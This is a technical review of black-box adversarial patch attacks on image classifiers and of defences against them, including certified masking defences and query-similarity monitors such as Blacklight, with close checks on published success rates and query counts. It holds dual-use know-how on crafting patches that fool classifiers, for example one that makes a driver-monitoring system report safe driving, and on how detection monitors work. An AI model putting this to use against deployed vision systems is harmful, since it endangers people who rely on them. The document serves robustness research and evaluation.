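A 50×50 patch has 7,500 colour values, and the search tests them on only 30 images at a time. Over thousands of iterations, it can overfit by keeping many changes that happen to work on those images at those positions but do nothing elsewhere.

Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.01 on the average image, but its effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. The summed loss over 30 random images would fall about 71% of the time. If the change instead raised the average loss by 0.01, the sum would still fall 29% of the time, and the search would accept the change. With 120 images, the search would judge such changes correctly about 86% of the time, but each iteration would take four times as many queries.

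Drawing new images lets the search use a small batch without overfitting to it. A colour that helped only on the old batch has no advantage on the new one, so it can be replaced once the search finds a better one. Croce and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, which trains networks on a different small batch at each step. They give no results for a run that keeps the same 30 images throughout, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

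Searching with more training images can produce more patches that work on new images, but the benefit depends on the search method. Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, searched for 7×7 patches on the small images of CIFAR-10 using only the classifier's labels. Each patch had to make the classifier mistake one class for another, which gives 90 pairs of classes. With 10 training images, 12 of the 90 patches worked on more than half the test images. The number rose to 19 with 30 training images, 22 with 50 and 25 with 100. HopSkipJump, an older label-only attack, did not benefit in the same way, producing 6, 9, 9 and 7 such patches with the same numbers of training images.

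Tao and colleagues made the task easier in one respect by choosing the patch's position early in the attack and keeping it for every image. They also tried a plain genetic algorithm, which produced only 4 patches that worked on more than half the images, while Sparse-RS, restricted to labels, produced 9. Keeping a population did not help here, although labels give any search much less information than scores do.

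### Results on VGG and the ResNet

Croce and colleagues made patches for ten randomly chosen target classes. They pasted each patch into 500 images at 100 random positions per image and counted how often the classifier predicted the target class. The table shows the average success rate over the ten classes.

| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made on the other network with gradients | 3.3% | 0.0% |
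| Gradient descent with estimated gradients | 35.1% | 15.5% |
| ZO-AdaMM | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| Sparse-RS with SignHunter | 63.9% | 13.8% |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack | 72.9% | 29.6% |
| Patch-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| White-box attack on the same network | 99.6% | 94.9% |

ZO-AdaMM also estimates gradients, but adapts its step sizes as it goes. On VGG, Patch-RS beat it by 25 percentage points. The Square Attack variant beat Patch-RS by 2.1 points, but its success rate varied by 3.6 points between random seeds, so the lead could be chance. The coloured starting squares and single-channel steps that distinguish Patch-RS bring no clear benefit here.

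The ResNet was much harder to fool. Patches worked 30.4% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by target class. Patches for "digital clock" worked 92.5% of the time, while the other nine classes averaged 23.5%. Patches for "colobus", a monkey, worked 80.1% of the time on VGG and never on the ResNet. A test with only one or two target classes could therefore make the same network look very weak or very robust.

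Results also varied widely with the random seed. On the ResNet, the success rate for "Rottweiler" averaged 44.4% with a standard deviation of 29.3 points over three seeds. If the first batch does determine the patch's broad pattern, an unlucky choice of images could explain some of this variation. Running several seeds and keeping the best patch would help, but each run takes 3 million queries.

The white-box results show that most of these failures came from the search. The white-box attack averaged 94.9% over ten classes, so every class must have reached at least 49%. If it used the same classes, a working "colobus" patch existed for the ResNet, but random search never found it.

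The same method can make universal frames. Frames six pixels wide succeeded on 55.5% of unseen images against VGG and 65.3% against the ResNet. Such a frame covers about 10% of the image, twice as much as the patch, and always sits in the same place. The ResNet was also easier to fool than VGG with image-specific frames.

### Evolving universal changes since 2025

Recent evolutionary work on ImageNet classifiers seems to have left universal patches aside. *IMPACT* and *STROKE* both optimize for single images. The closest work comes from Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, who evolve one faint pattern that covers the whole image. Their genetic algorithm maximizes

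$$\text{fitness}=\Gamma(\Delta)-\lambda\max\big(0,\|\Delta\|-\epsilon\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how often the pattern $\Delta$ causes misclassification, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a pattern stronger than $\epsilon$. The limit $\epsilon$ falls from 85 to 35 during the run, so the pattern has to become fainter. Like Croce and colleagues, they change the images periodically to prevent overfitting. They also drop elitism, so a pattern that did well under an earlier, looser limit has to qualify again.

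After 64 generations, the pattern lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16. It is unclear how much of this drop came from evolution. In the run that Wang and colleagues illustrate, evolution mainly made the pattern less visible. The misclassification score rose only from 0.5156 in the first generation to 0.5469, which would be an increase from 33 to 35 images in a batch of 64.

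*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* describes an earlier universal patch for object detectors that took about 110,000 queries. That attack searched the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, and it lowered the average precision of a small detector, Tiny-YOLOv3, to 23%. Reducing the search space in this way might also let universal patches for classifiers be found with fewer queries, but the 110,000 figure isn't directly comparable with the 3 million queries of Sparse-RS.

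### Trying a patch on another classifier

A tester could avoid most of these queries by making the patch on a network whose weights are known and then trying it on the network under test. Croce and colleagues tried this with 200 training images and 1,000 gradient steps. The patches worked almost perfectly on unseen images when tested on the network they were made on. On the other network, patches made on VGG never produced the target class, and patches made on the ResNet did so at most 3.3% of the time. The patches had overfitted to the network used to make them, which changing the training images cannot prevent.

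This experiment used only two networks and patches made with gradients. Croce and colleagues give no transfer results for the patches that random search found. By contrast, *BB-Patch* (2024) describes a patch that works across architectures, trained with gradients estimated from a model's outputs. In its example, a classifier that watches for distracted drivers reports safe driving when the driver uses the patch. The two findings need not conflict, because making an unfamiliar network output one particular class out of 1,000 is a demanding test.

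Gupta and colleagues tested whether image-specific attacks transfer between networks by generating *STROKE* images on one network at 2% coverage and showing them to others. Transfer was moderate between related convolutional networks and lower between convolutional networks and transformers. They counted a success whenever the second network's prediction changed, even if its original prediction was wrong. Random coloured bars would also change some predictions, so a fair test would subtract the rate at which they do.

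The attack also stops at the first misclassification, which leaves many images barely past the first network's decision boundary. Continuing the search until the margin was larger might produce images that transfer better, but it would take more queries.

### Photographing the result

Gupta and colleagues also ran a small camera test. They photographed adversarial images with a Pixel 7 phone from 20 cm away, without tilting it, and sent the photographs to a ResNet-50. *STROKE* succeeded on 99% of the images as digital files and 46% as photographs. In a similar test, *IMPACT*'s success rate fell from 85% to 52%.

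These figures show a large loss under easy conditions, but they aren't enough to rank the two attacks. Gupta and colleagues don't state how many images they used, and it would take more than 500 photographs per attack to distinguish a six-point gap from chance. *IMPACT*'s digital success rate here is also well below the 95.8% in their main comparison, so the camera test probably used different images or settings. The classifier may also have misclassified some photographs of the unaltered images, but they report no error rate for these.

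The camera captured complete altered images, so the test provides little evidence about stickers on real objects. Yang and colleagues designed *IMPACT* to merge nearby regions so that its patches could be used physically, but the drop to 52% shows that merging doesn't make them reliable in front of a camera.

A patch can fail as the camera moves away, because neighbouring colours blend and fine patterns disappear. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that changes in distance and viewing angle invariably weaken an attack, and that most real-world tests are limited and qualitative. Patches made by Patch-RS are likely to weaken badly with distance, because the method finishes by changing single pixels between extreme values, and blurring removes that kind of detail.

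A search can favour patches that survive printing by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, which encourages smooth areas of colour. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) includes a small penalty of this kind in its loss when attacking a model that recommends an action based on a road scene. The search uses a natural evolution strategy, which tests random changes in pairs and moves the patch in the direction that worked best. Testing 20 pairs in each of 150 iterations takes about 6,000 queries per patch.

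The sum can also include different viewing conditions. Brown and colleagues did this with gradients, training their toaster sticker at random sizes and rotations. A score-only search could test each candidate patch at several sizes, angles and brightness levels, but ten versions of each of 30 images would take 300 queries per iteration, or 30 million over the 100,000 iterations that Croce and colleagues ran.

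## Testing classifiers that have defences

The attacks described so far were mostly tested on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A defender can train the network on attacked images, design it so that a small region of the image cannot determine the output, or hide the scores and monitor for suspicious queries. The first two defences change which patches work, while the third only makes a working patch harder to find.

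Williams and Li attacked three defended ImageNet classifiers with the same 40×40 patches and 10,000-query budget they used on undefended ones. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on clean images, then the share of initially correct images it still got right after the attack. CamoPatch, their own attack, blends the patch into the image.

| Classifier | Clean images | After CamoPatch | After Patch-RS |
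|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| BagNet with PatchGuard | 55.1% | 3.2% | 5.8% |

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training alters the training images to make the network fail, usually with small changes spread over the whole image, and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. Both patch attacks succeeded about four percentage points more often on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one.

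The trained network is also less accurate than the ordinary one before any attack. If the attacked images are typical of those each network classifies correctly, CamoPatch would leave the trained network correct on 3.8% of all images, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary network.

However, the patches had to change the image more. CamoPatch's average distance from the original pixels was 0.15 on the trained ResNet-50 and 0.08 on the ordinary one. Adv-watermark, which can only overlay a half-transparent logo, did worse against the trained network: 44% of images were still classified correctly, compared with 35% for the ordinary one. Training seems to have made the network less sensitive to moderate changes, which helps little against an attack that can use any colour.

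Williams and Li conclude from the WideResNet's better result that its architecture is inherently more robust. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between the two trained networks is seven points with CamoPatch but only 2.4 with Patch-RS.

Gupta and colleagues tested STROKE, which places coloured bars over the image, on two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. At a nominal coverage of 2%, it fooled both on every image. It needed an average of 381 queries for one and 243 for the other, fewer than the 796 it needed for an ordinary ResNet-50.

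### Why small changes are poor preparation for patches

Those two networks learned to resist much smaller changes than a patch can make. One training limit allowed each colour value to change by at most 4 levels out of 255, while a patch can change a value by all 255.

The other limit allowed a total $l_2$ distance of 3.0, with colour values between 0 and 1. Twenty-one of STROKE's bars change about 3,000 colour values. If each changes by 0.5, the distance is

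$$0.5\times\sqrt{3{,}024}\approx 27.5,$$

or nine times the limit. Spread evenly over a whole 224×224 image, a distance of 3.0 would change each value by only about two levels.

Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to keep the same answer when a training image is changed slightly, but leaves its behaviour under larger changes largely untested. It can even make that behaviour worse. Williams and Li suggest that a strongly altered patch makes the image less like the training data, which would explain why the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse than the ordinary one. They did not test this explanation. The network's lower accuracy on clean images suggests another explanation, that the true class often has a smaller lead over the other classes before the patch is added.

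### Training on patches

A more direct defence is to train the network on patched images. Rao and colleagues did this in 2020 with their white-box attack, which also optimizes the patch's position. Optimizing the position matters because a network trained on randomly placed patches might still fail when an attacker finds a more effective position. The training made their networks considerably more robust on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs, without lowering their accuracy on unpatched images.

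Making the training patches with a score-only search would take a great deal of computation on ImageNet. The training set has about 1.28 million images, so using 1,000 queries on each would take about 1.3 billion queries for a single pass, and training usually takes many passes. Making the patches with gradients is more practical, but the tester should then include an attack that works differently, because a network can learn to resist the patches one method tends to produce and still fail against others.

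Later work on ImageNet has focused more on defences with a mathematical guarantee, and on training networks to suit them. Williams and Li propose adding camouflaged patches to the training data but did not test this. Neither they nor Gupta and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier trained on patches, so their results do not show how many queries such a classifier would withstand.

### How PatchGuard limits a patch

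Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) began *PatchGuard* by examining why small patches work so well. A ResNet-50 divides the image into a grid, produces scores for each cell, then averages them. Each cell's scores can depend on a region of 483×483 pixels, larger than the whole image, so a patch anywhere can affect most of them. In a test with patches covering 3% of the image, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong on 99.9% of images. The patches also produced a few extremely large local scores, which dominated the average.

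PatchGuard addresses both problems. It uses a network such as BagNet-17, whose local scores each depend on only 17×17 pixels. There are 26×26 of them, spaced eight pixels apart, so a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect a square of at most

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+16}{8}\right\rceil$$

local scores on each side. A 32×32 patch can affect 36 of the 676.

For each class, PatchGuard then finds the $w\times w$ window with the most evidence for that class, masks it, and adds up the rest. Negative scores count as zero. If a patch creates strong evidence for a wrong class, the mask removes it. If the patch's evidence is weak enough to avoid the mask, the mask removes at least as much evidence elsewhere. Either way, the patch cannot raise a wrong class's total above the evidence that class already had outside the patch.

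A patch can still lower the true class's total. At worst, it wipes out all the evidence beneath it, and the mask then removes the strongest remaining window as well. An image is certified if the true class still wins for every possible patch position $W$ and every wrong class $r$:

$$\sum_{i\notin W\cup V} e_y(i)\;\ge\;\sum_{i\notin W} e_r(i).$$

Here $e_r(i)$ is the evidence for class $r$ at place $i$, $y$ is the true class, and $V$ is the window the mask removes from the true class. Suppose the true class has 100 units of evidence, and the patch destroys 20 and the mask removes another 25. The true class keeps 55, so a wrong class with 40 units outside the patch cannot outscore it.

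This calculation covers every possible patch content, so it holds for random search, evolution and white-box attacks. On a certified image, a search can lower the margin loss by destroying evidence for the true class, but it cannot bring the loss below zero.

### Whether the attacks broke the guarantee

The guarantee covers one square patch up to a size chosen in advance, and it holds for only some images. Xiang and colleagues report the following results for BagNet-17 on ImageNet. The last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

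| Largest patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Share of correct images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 55.1% | 32.3% | 59% |
| 2% of pixels | 54.6% | 26.0% | 48% |
| 3% of pixels | 54.1% | 19.7% | 36% |

The last row's guarantee for 3% patches also holds for CamoPatch's 40×40 patch, which covers 3.2% of the image. The mask has to cover whole places in the grid, and a 3% patch, about 39 pixels wide, needs the same seven-place window as a 40-pixel patch. With that setting, any attack using one such patch should leave at least about 36% of the initially correct images correct. CamoPatch left 3.2% correct, and Patch-RS left 5.8%.

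The guarantee is a theorem, so the tested classifier must have had a different setup or a fault. Its clean accuracy of 55.1% matches the setting for 1% patches, which uses a window five places wide and covers patches up to 24 pixels wide. A 40×40 patch can affect 49 local scores, but the mask removes only 25, so with that setting the attack would have been outside the guarantee.

This explanation is uncertain because Williams and Li call the network BagNet9, whose local scores each depend on 9×9 pixels, but the matching accuracy is for BagNet-17. Using the smaller version probably does not explain the result by itself. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, BagNet9 had a certified accuracy of 79.8% against 3% patches, compared with 83.0% for BagNet-17.

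The test shows that this setup was easy to fool, but not how well PatchGuard works with a mask of the right size. Preparing for 3% patches instead of 1% lowers clean accuracy by only one point, so a fair test would use the larger mask. The tester should also run the certification on every attacked image. If an attack with a patch of the permitted size succeeds on a certified image, the program or its settings are wrong.

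STROKE's test also falls outside the guarantee, in this case because it spreads separate bars over the image. Gupta and colleagues attacked BagNet-17 defended by PatchGuard at a nominal coverage of 2% and succeeded on 55.2% of images, with an average of 4,817 queries. A 24×2 bar parallel to the image's edges can affect up to 15 local scores, and a slanting one can affect more. Twenty-one bars could therefore affect a large share of the 676 local scores, but PatchGuard removes only one window per class.

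The high mean comes almost entirely from failed attacks. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the successful attacks took about 610 on average, slightly fewer than on an ordinary ResNet-50. PatchGuard seems to have protected some images for the whole run without slowing the attack on the others.

STROKE's lower success rate is surprising if both tests used PatchGuard in the same way, because its bars can affect many more local scores than CamoPatch's single patch. The gap may be due more to differences in networks and mask sizes than to the attacks. The choice of attack still matters, however. In Williams and Li's test, PatchGuard still classified 72.8% of images correctly under Rao and colleagues' attack, run with estimated gradients, so a tester who ran only that attack would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

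### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences lose much less clean accuracy than PatchGuard. Many mask the image itself, so they can use standard networks. They use a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size. If the network gives the right label under every pair of masks, a patch cannot change the final answer. One mask hides the patch, whatever it contains, and the network still gives the right label when any second mask is added.

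The program classifies an incoming image once under each mask. If a masked copy gets a different label from the original image, the program classifies that copy again with each possible second mask added. It adopts the new label only if no second mask changes it.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares recent defences on ImageNet, all using vision transformers. PatchCURE (2024) and the paper's own defence, MRCert, use masks. VOT-CrossCert uses smoothing, which combines the network's predictions from many partial views of the image. The table also includes PatchGuard's result for patches covering 2% of the image, which are about 32 pixels wide.

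| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16×16 patch | Certified, 32×32 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | – | 26.0% |

PatchCURE certifies twice as many images as PatchGuard against a 32×32 patch. A patch of that size can fool PatchCURE on at most about 34% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, however many queries the attack uses. Patch-RS fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on over 90% of images with a patch of about the same size.

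Zhou and colleagues also placed 32×32 patches from a real attack on 500 images. The undefended network misclassified every image, while PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly. An attack aimed at PatchCURE might lower this accuracy further, but the certificate sets a minimum of 53.4%. Apart from sampling error, accuracy under the strongest possible attack is therefore between these two figures. Reporting both is more informative than reporting only the attack's success rate.

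The guarantees weaken quickly with more patches. The condition that protects PatchCURE against two patches holds for 38.7% of images when the patches are 16×16 pixels and 15.6% when they are 32×32. At 48×48, neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert can certify any image against two patches. A certificate for one patch therefore does not cover *IMPACT* or STROKE, which can change several separate regions.

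PatchCURE certifies clean images before the system goes into use. If an image already contains a patch that fools the network, PatchCURE may still recover the right label but cannot certify it. MRCert can certify the label of such an image by using up to four masks at once. In the test with real patches, it recovered and certified the right label for 35.1% of the images that fooled the network when the patches were 16×16 pixels, and 24.8% when they were 32×32. The tradeoff is lower certified accuracy on clean images, as the table shows. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

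Some defences guarantee only a warning when a patch changes the label, which is easier than recovering the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified detection of 32×32 patches on 70.1% of ImageNet images with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet. Three earlier detectors reached 64.9% and 55.9%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because a system that only warns still needs another way to find the right label. *CertMask* (2025) also uses masks and aims for the best possible coverage of the places a patch could be.

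A masking defence chooses its label by comparing many masked copies of the image, so it has no single obvious set of scores for a score-based search to use. The tester has to state which scores the search received and count success by the defence's final label. Against a detector, an attack should count as successful only if the label is wrong and the detector gives no warning.

### Hiding or rounding the scores

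A service can make the search harder without changing the network, by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes this as an easy defence against score-based attacks.

Rounding the confidence scores hides the small improvements that a search builds on. If a recolouring lowers the true class's probability from 0.998 to 0.996, a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 1.00 both times, so a random search that accepts only a lower loss rejects the change. This affects confidently classified images most, because early changes often have little effect on their probabilities.

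Noise causes a different error when it gives a poor patch an unusually low loss. The search then keeps that loss as its best so far and rejects better patches whose noise was less favourable.

Neither measure removes the patches that fool the network. Chen and colleagues' label-only tests showed that a search can succeed without scores when the patch covers about 10% of the image, so these measures offer limited protection, at least against large patches.

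Hidden scores can also make a weak network look robust. A tester who owns the classifier should measure its robustness by running the patch search with full scores, then repeat the search with the output the public service returns. The difference between the results shows how much of the apparent robustness depends on keeping the scores secret.

### Spotting runs of similar queries

A search sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A service can store a short summary of each query and flag any new query that closely resembles an earlier one. According to *AdvQDet* (2024), this kind of monitoring can also detect attempts to copy a model by querying it many times.

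Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe an early system that can handle ImageNet images. Blacklight works as follows.

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Join the rows of the image into one long list, and take every run of 50 consecutive values.
3. Turn each run into a code with a secret hash function, which gives the same code for the same run but doesn't reveal its contents.
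4. Keep 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Raise an alarm if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks that make small changes to the whole image. On ImageNet, they ran each attack on 50 images.

| Attack | Information used | Mean queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 3 | 97.6% |
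| NES | Labels | 6 | 95.2% |
| Boundary | Labels | 48 | 94.9% |
| ECO | Scores | 2 | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 7 | 98.3% |

Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Flagging most of the queries matters because an attacker can switch accounts after a single detection and continue the attack. On CIFAR-10, an older detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded.

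Li and colleagues did not test patch searches, but their method should detect the usual ones quickly. When Patch-RS moves a 40×40 patch, only the pixels at the old and new positions change. By a rough count, at least 91% of the 50-value runs stay the same, so about 45 of the 50 codes should match. Recolouring the patch without moving it changes even fewer runs.

Blacklight's false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, but that figure comes from standard test images, which mostly show unrelated scenes. A fixed camera sends many similar images even when there is no attack. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check. After their system finds a group of similar queries, it examines how the scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier scores, which leaves a pattern that Lee and colleagues do not expect in ordinary camera footage.

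They report a detection rate of up to 100% on four attacks, including Square Attack, from which Patch-RS takes its content steps. The false-alarm rate was at most 6%, while another recent detector had a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. Even 6% could be too high for a busy service that blocks customers automatically. Query monitors also have known weaknesses, so they cannot replace a robust classifier.

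A tester should normally switch the monitor off while measuring the classifier, since rejected queries would make the search fail for reasons unrelated to the network. The tester can then run the recorded queries through the monitor in their original order. This shows how many queries the search could have made before the first alarm, and whether it had found a working patch by then.

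## Checking whether reported query counts can be compared

When a mean counts each failed attack at the full query budget, a reader can still recover the average for the successful attacks alone. For a reported mean $m$, a success rate $s$ and a query budget $Q$,

$$\text{mean over successes}=\frac{m-(1-s)\,Q}{s}.$$

Patch-RS's successful attacks with 20×20 patches average about 1,070 queries on VGG and 950 on the ResNet. The ResNet's average is lower, even though the attack failed there more often, because the average excludes the hardest images, where the attack failed.

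The formula works only if the reported mean covers the attacked images and no others. Croce and colleagues started with 500 images, and their robust errors and success rates imply that the ResNet classified about 389 of them correctly. If the other 111 had been included in the mean as zero queries each, no mean in the targeted test could exceed 38,900, which is 389/500 of the 50,000-query budget. The attack with estimated gradients has a mean of 45,370, so the misclassified images cannot have been counted this way.

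### When the choice of average reverses a ranking

Gupta and colleagues ran three attacks on ResNet-50 at a nominal coverage of 2% with 10,000 queries. The last two columns are calculated from their numbers.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, all images | Mean queries, successes only | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 650 | 810 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 440 | 880 |
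| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 860 | 1,690 |

STROKE has the lowest mean over all images, but IMPACT's successful attacks took about a third fewer queries than STROKE's. The ranking over all images depends on how many queries are counted for each failure. The two means would be equal at about 8,350 queries per failure, and IMPACT's would be lower at any smaller figure. STROKE also solved 2.6% more of the images, probably hard ones that raised its mean over successes. Comparing the attacks only on images that both solved would remove this effect, but it requires results for each image.

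An attack that stops early can have a low mean query count even if it rarely succeeds. In Croce and colleagues' targeted test on the ResNet, TPA averaged 31,690 queries, slightly fewer than the 32,290 for Sparse-RS with Square Attack's content steps, but it succeeded on only 6.0% of images, compared with 53.7%. If TPA's failures had counted at the full budget, they alone would have brought its mean to at least 47,000. Dividing the mean by the success rate gives about 528,000 queries per success for TPA and 60,000 for the other attack.

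This suggests a quick check on any published mean. If failed attacks count at the full budget, the mean cannot be lower than the failure rate times the budget. A mean only just above that limit is also worth checking. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 5,000 queries, Gupta and colleagues report a success rate of 98.1% and a mean of 98.5 queries for Patch-RS. Failures would account for 95 of those queries, leaving about four per successful attack, compared with 48 on CIFAR-10. Either one of the first few patches worked on nearly every CIFAR-100 image, or the failures were not counted at the full budget.

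Median query counts can also mislead. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports a median of 49 queries for PatchBandit, its attack on object detectors, and describes this as over three orders of magnitude fewer than earlier work. The comparison is apparently with the universal patch that took about 110,000 queries. That patch can be reused on new images without more queries, whereas PatchBandit has to search again for each one. At 49 queries per image, PatchBandit would use more queries in total after about 2,200 images, and sooner if its mean is higher than its median.

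### Patch-RS on ResNet-50 in four papers

Four papers give untargeted results for Patch-RS on ResNet-50, all with a budget of 10,000 queries. The figures from Yang and colleagues are the ones Gupta and colleagues copied from the *IMPACT* paper.

| Tested by | Coverage | Success rate | Mean queries | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | 0.8% | 79.5% | 2,808 | 950 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1% | 83.3% | 2,406 | 880 |
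| Yang and colleagues | 1% | 88.2% | 1,990 | 920 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2% | 92.4% | 1,557 | 860 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2% | 93.6% | 1,408 | 820 |
| Williams and Li | 3.2% | 84.1% | – | – |

Successful attacks took similar numbers of queries in all five rows where this number can be calculated. The results differ mainly in how many images the attack failed on. The first five success rates rise with patch size, although the two for 1% coverage differ by five percentage points. Williams and Li's larger patch, however, succeeded less often than the 2% patches.

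Chance cannot explain a gap of more than eight points, because the margin of error is less than three points on each side. Several other differences might:

- **Image selection.** Williams and Li describe their 1,000 images as "correctly classified by each classifier". If this means that all six of their classifiers had to be right, the sample contains unusually easy photographs, which should be harder to attack. One of the six was right on only 55% of clean images, so the filter would have been strict.
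- **Model weights.** PyTorch's image library, torchvision, distributes two sets of ResNet-50 weights, with clean accuracies of about 76% and 81%. Williams and Li report 76.1%, which matches the older set. Gupta and colleagues don't name their set, but their Patch-RS results also point to the older one, so weights are an unlikely cause here.
- **Preprocessing.** The usual procedure shrinks a photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and cuts out the central 224×224. Shrinking the shorter side straight to 224 makes the object about a quarter smaller in area, so a patch of fixed size hides more of it. Williams and Li mention only resizing. If they skipped the larger intermediate size, their attack should have become easier, which is the opposite of what happened.
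- **Attack settings.** Croce and colleagues used 40×40 patches only for targeted attacks, which start with smaller squares and move the patch less often. Williams and Li used the recommended settings but don't specify whether these were the targeted ones.

Results on the other two networks make image selection seem the most likely of the four explanations. Williams and Li's Patch-RS success rate on VGG-16 was 93.2%, close to the 94.4% in the *IMPACT* paper at 2% coverage. On ViT-B/16 it was 81.0%, compared with 91.8% in the *IMPACT* paper. A general fault in the attack would probably have lowered the VGG-16 result too, while an easy sample of images could affect the three networks differently. Only a rerun on a known set of images could confirm this explanation.

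A network's name may not identify which version was tested. The network that Croce and colleagues call VGG is VGG-16-BN, which uses batch normalization to rescale the signals between layers. Williams and Li call theirs VGG-16, but its clean accuracy of 73.36% is the figure torchvision lists for the version with batch normalization. The plain version reaches 71.6%.

### Whether each image stays within the coverage limit

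Patch-RS fixes the size of its square before it starts, so its patch can exceed the area limit only through rounding. On a 224×224 image, 2% is about 1,004 pixels, which falls between a 31×31 patch (961 pixels) and a 32×32 patch (1,024 pixels).

STROKE instead controls the average coverage of the whole batch. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm adds strokes until this average, which includes images already solved, reaches the threshold. Solved images receive no more strokes, so they keep the average low while the others accumulate more. Suppose 80% of the images are solved after five 24×2 strokes, which cover about 0.5% of each image. For the batch to average 2%, the remaining images would have to average about 8%, or roughly 85 strokes each. The algorithm has a cap on the number of strokes that could prevent this, but the published list of settings gives no value for it.

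On VGG-16, the batch probably never reached the threshold. The attack uses 25 queries per stroke, so at the 2% setting, a mean of 176 queries allows about eight strokes per image, which cover at most 0.8% of its pixels. At the 1% setting, a mean of 231 queries allows about ten thinner strokes, or 0.5%. Unless the stroke cap applied or the images ran in small batches, the search on VGG-16 only added strokes, and the two settings differed only in stroke width. A typical image then had much less than the nominal coverage, but at the 2% setting, an image that took 1,000 queries would have 40 strokes, which could cover almost 4% of its pixels.

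The excess should be smaller in difficult tests. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, few images drop out before the strokes reach 2%, so nearly all receive the same number.

Gupta and colleagues' program records the coverage and number of strokes for each image, so they could recount the successes, leaving out any image above the limit, without sending another query. Until someone does this, STROKE's success rates at "2%" are not directly comparable with those of an attack that can never exceed 2%.

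### What the matched rerun settles

The main comparison uses copied baselines, but Gupta and colleagues also ran all three attacks themselves on one NVIDIA H200 graphics card, using ResNet-50 at 2% coverage.

The rerun removes most of STROKE's query advantage over IMPACT. STROKE's mean of 796 queries is 24% below IMPACT's published figure of 1,044, but only 5% below the 839 from the rerun. This 43-query difference could easily be due to chance, because with 500 images the few failures alone give the difference a standard error of about 100 queries if the two runs are treated as independent. STROKE's lead over Patch-RS is much larger and remained in the rerun.

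Patch-RS and STROKE seem to have been tested on different sets of images, although Gupta and colleagues say that the attacks used the same ones. An appendix gives Patch-RS's success rates as 83.29% at 1% coverage and 92.43% at 2%. No whole number of successes among 500 images produces either rate, even averaged over three runs, but 319 and 354 successes among 383 images match them. The rates on ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and DenseNet-121 similarly fit totals of 402, 413 and 369 images. These four totals are 74% to 83% of 500, about the share of photographs that such networks classify correctly. Patch-RS therefore seems to have attacked only the correctly classified images in a sample of 500, while STROKE attacked 500 images that were all correctly classified.

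This doesn't obviously favour either attack, since both sets contain only images that the network classified correctly. But it means differences between the images no longer cancel out. STROKE's six-point lead on ResNet-50 is still too large to be chance, though its 0.9-point lead on ViT-B/16 could be.

STROKE's ImageNet success rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which is what a single run on 500 images would give. Averages over three random seeds would usually include other values, so the published rates may not show how much STROKE varies between runs.

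The rerun covers untargeted attacks on one network at one size. STROKE's largest leads over IMPACT, in targeted attacks on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, still depend on copied figures. Results for Patch-RS on ViT-B/16 suggest that rerunning those attacks could change the figures considerably. At 2% coverage, Patch-RS's successful attacks averaged about 770 queries in the *IMPACT* paper and 2,490 when Gupta and colleagues ran it.

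Numerical precision might explain part of that gap. Gupta and colleagues ran the networks in bfloat16, a number format that stores a logit between 8 and 16 only to the nearest sixteenth. If their Patch-RS runs used it too, the search would have missed many small improvements and taken longer. On ResNet-50, however, the successful attacks took about as many queries as in the *IMPACT* paper, so low precision would have to affect ViT-B/16 much more than ResNet-50. Rerunning both networks in full precision would test this.

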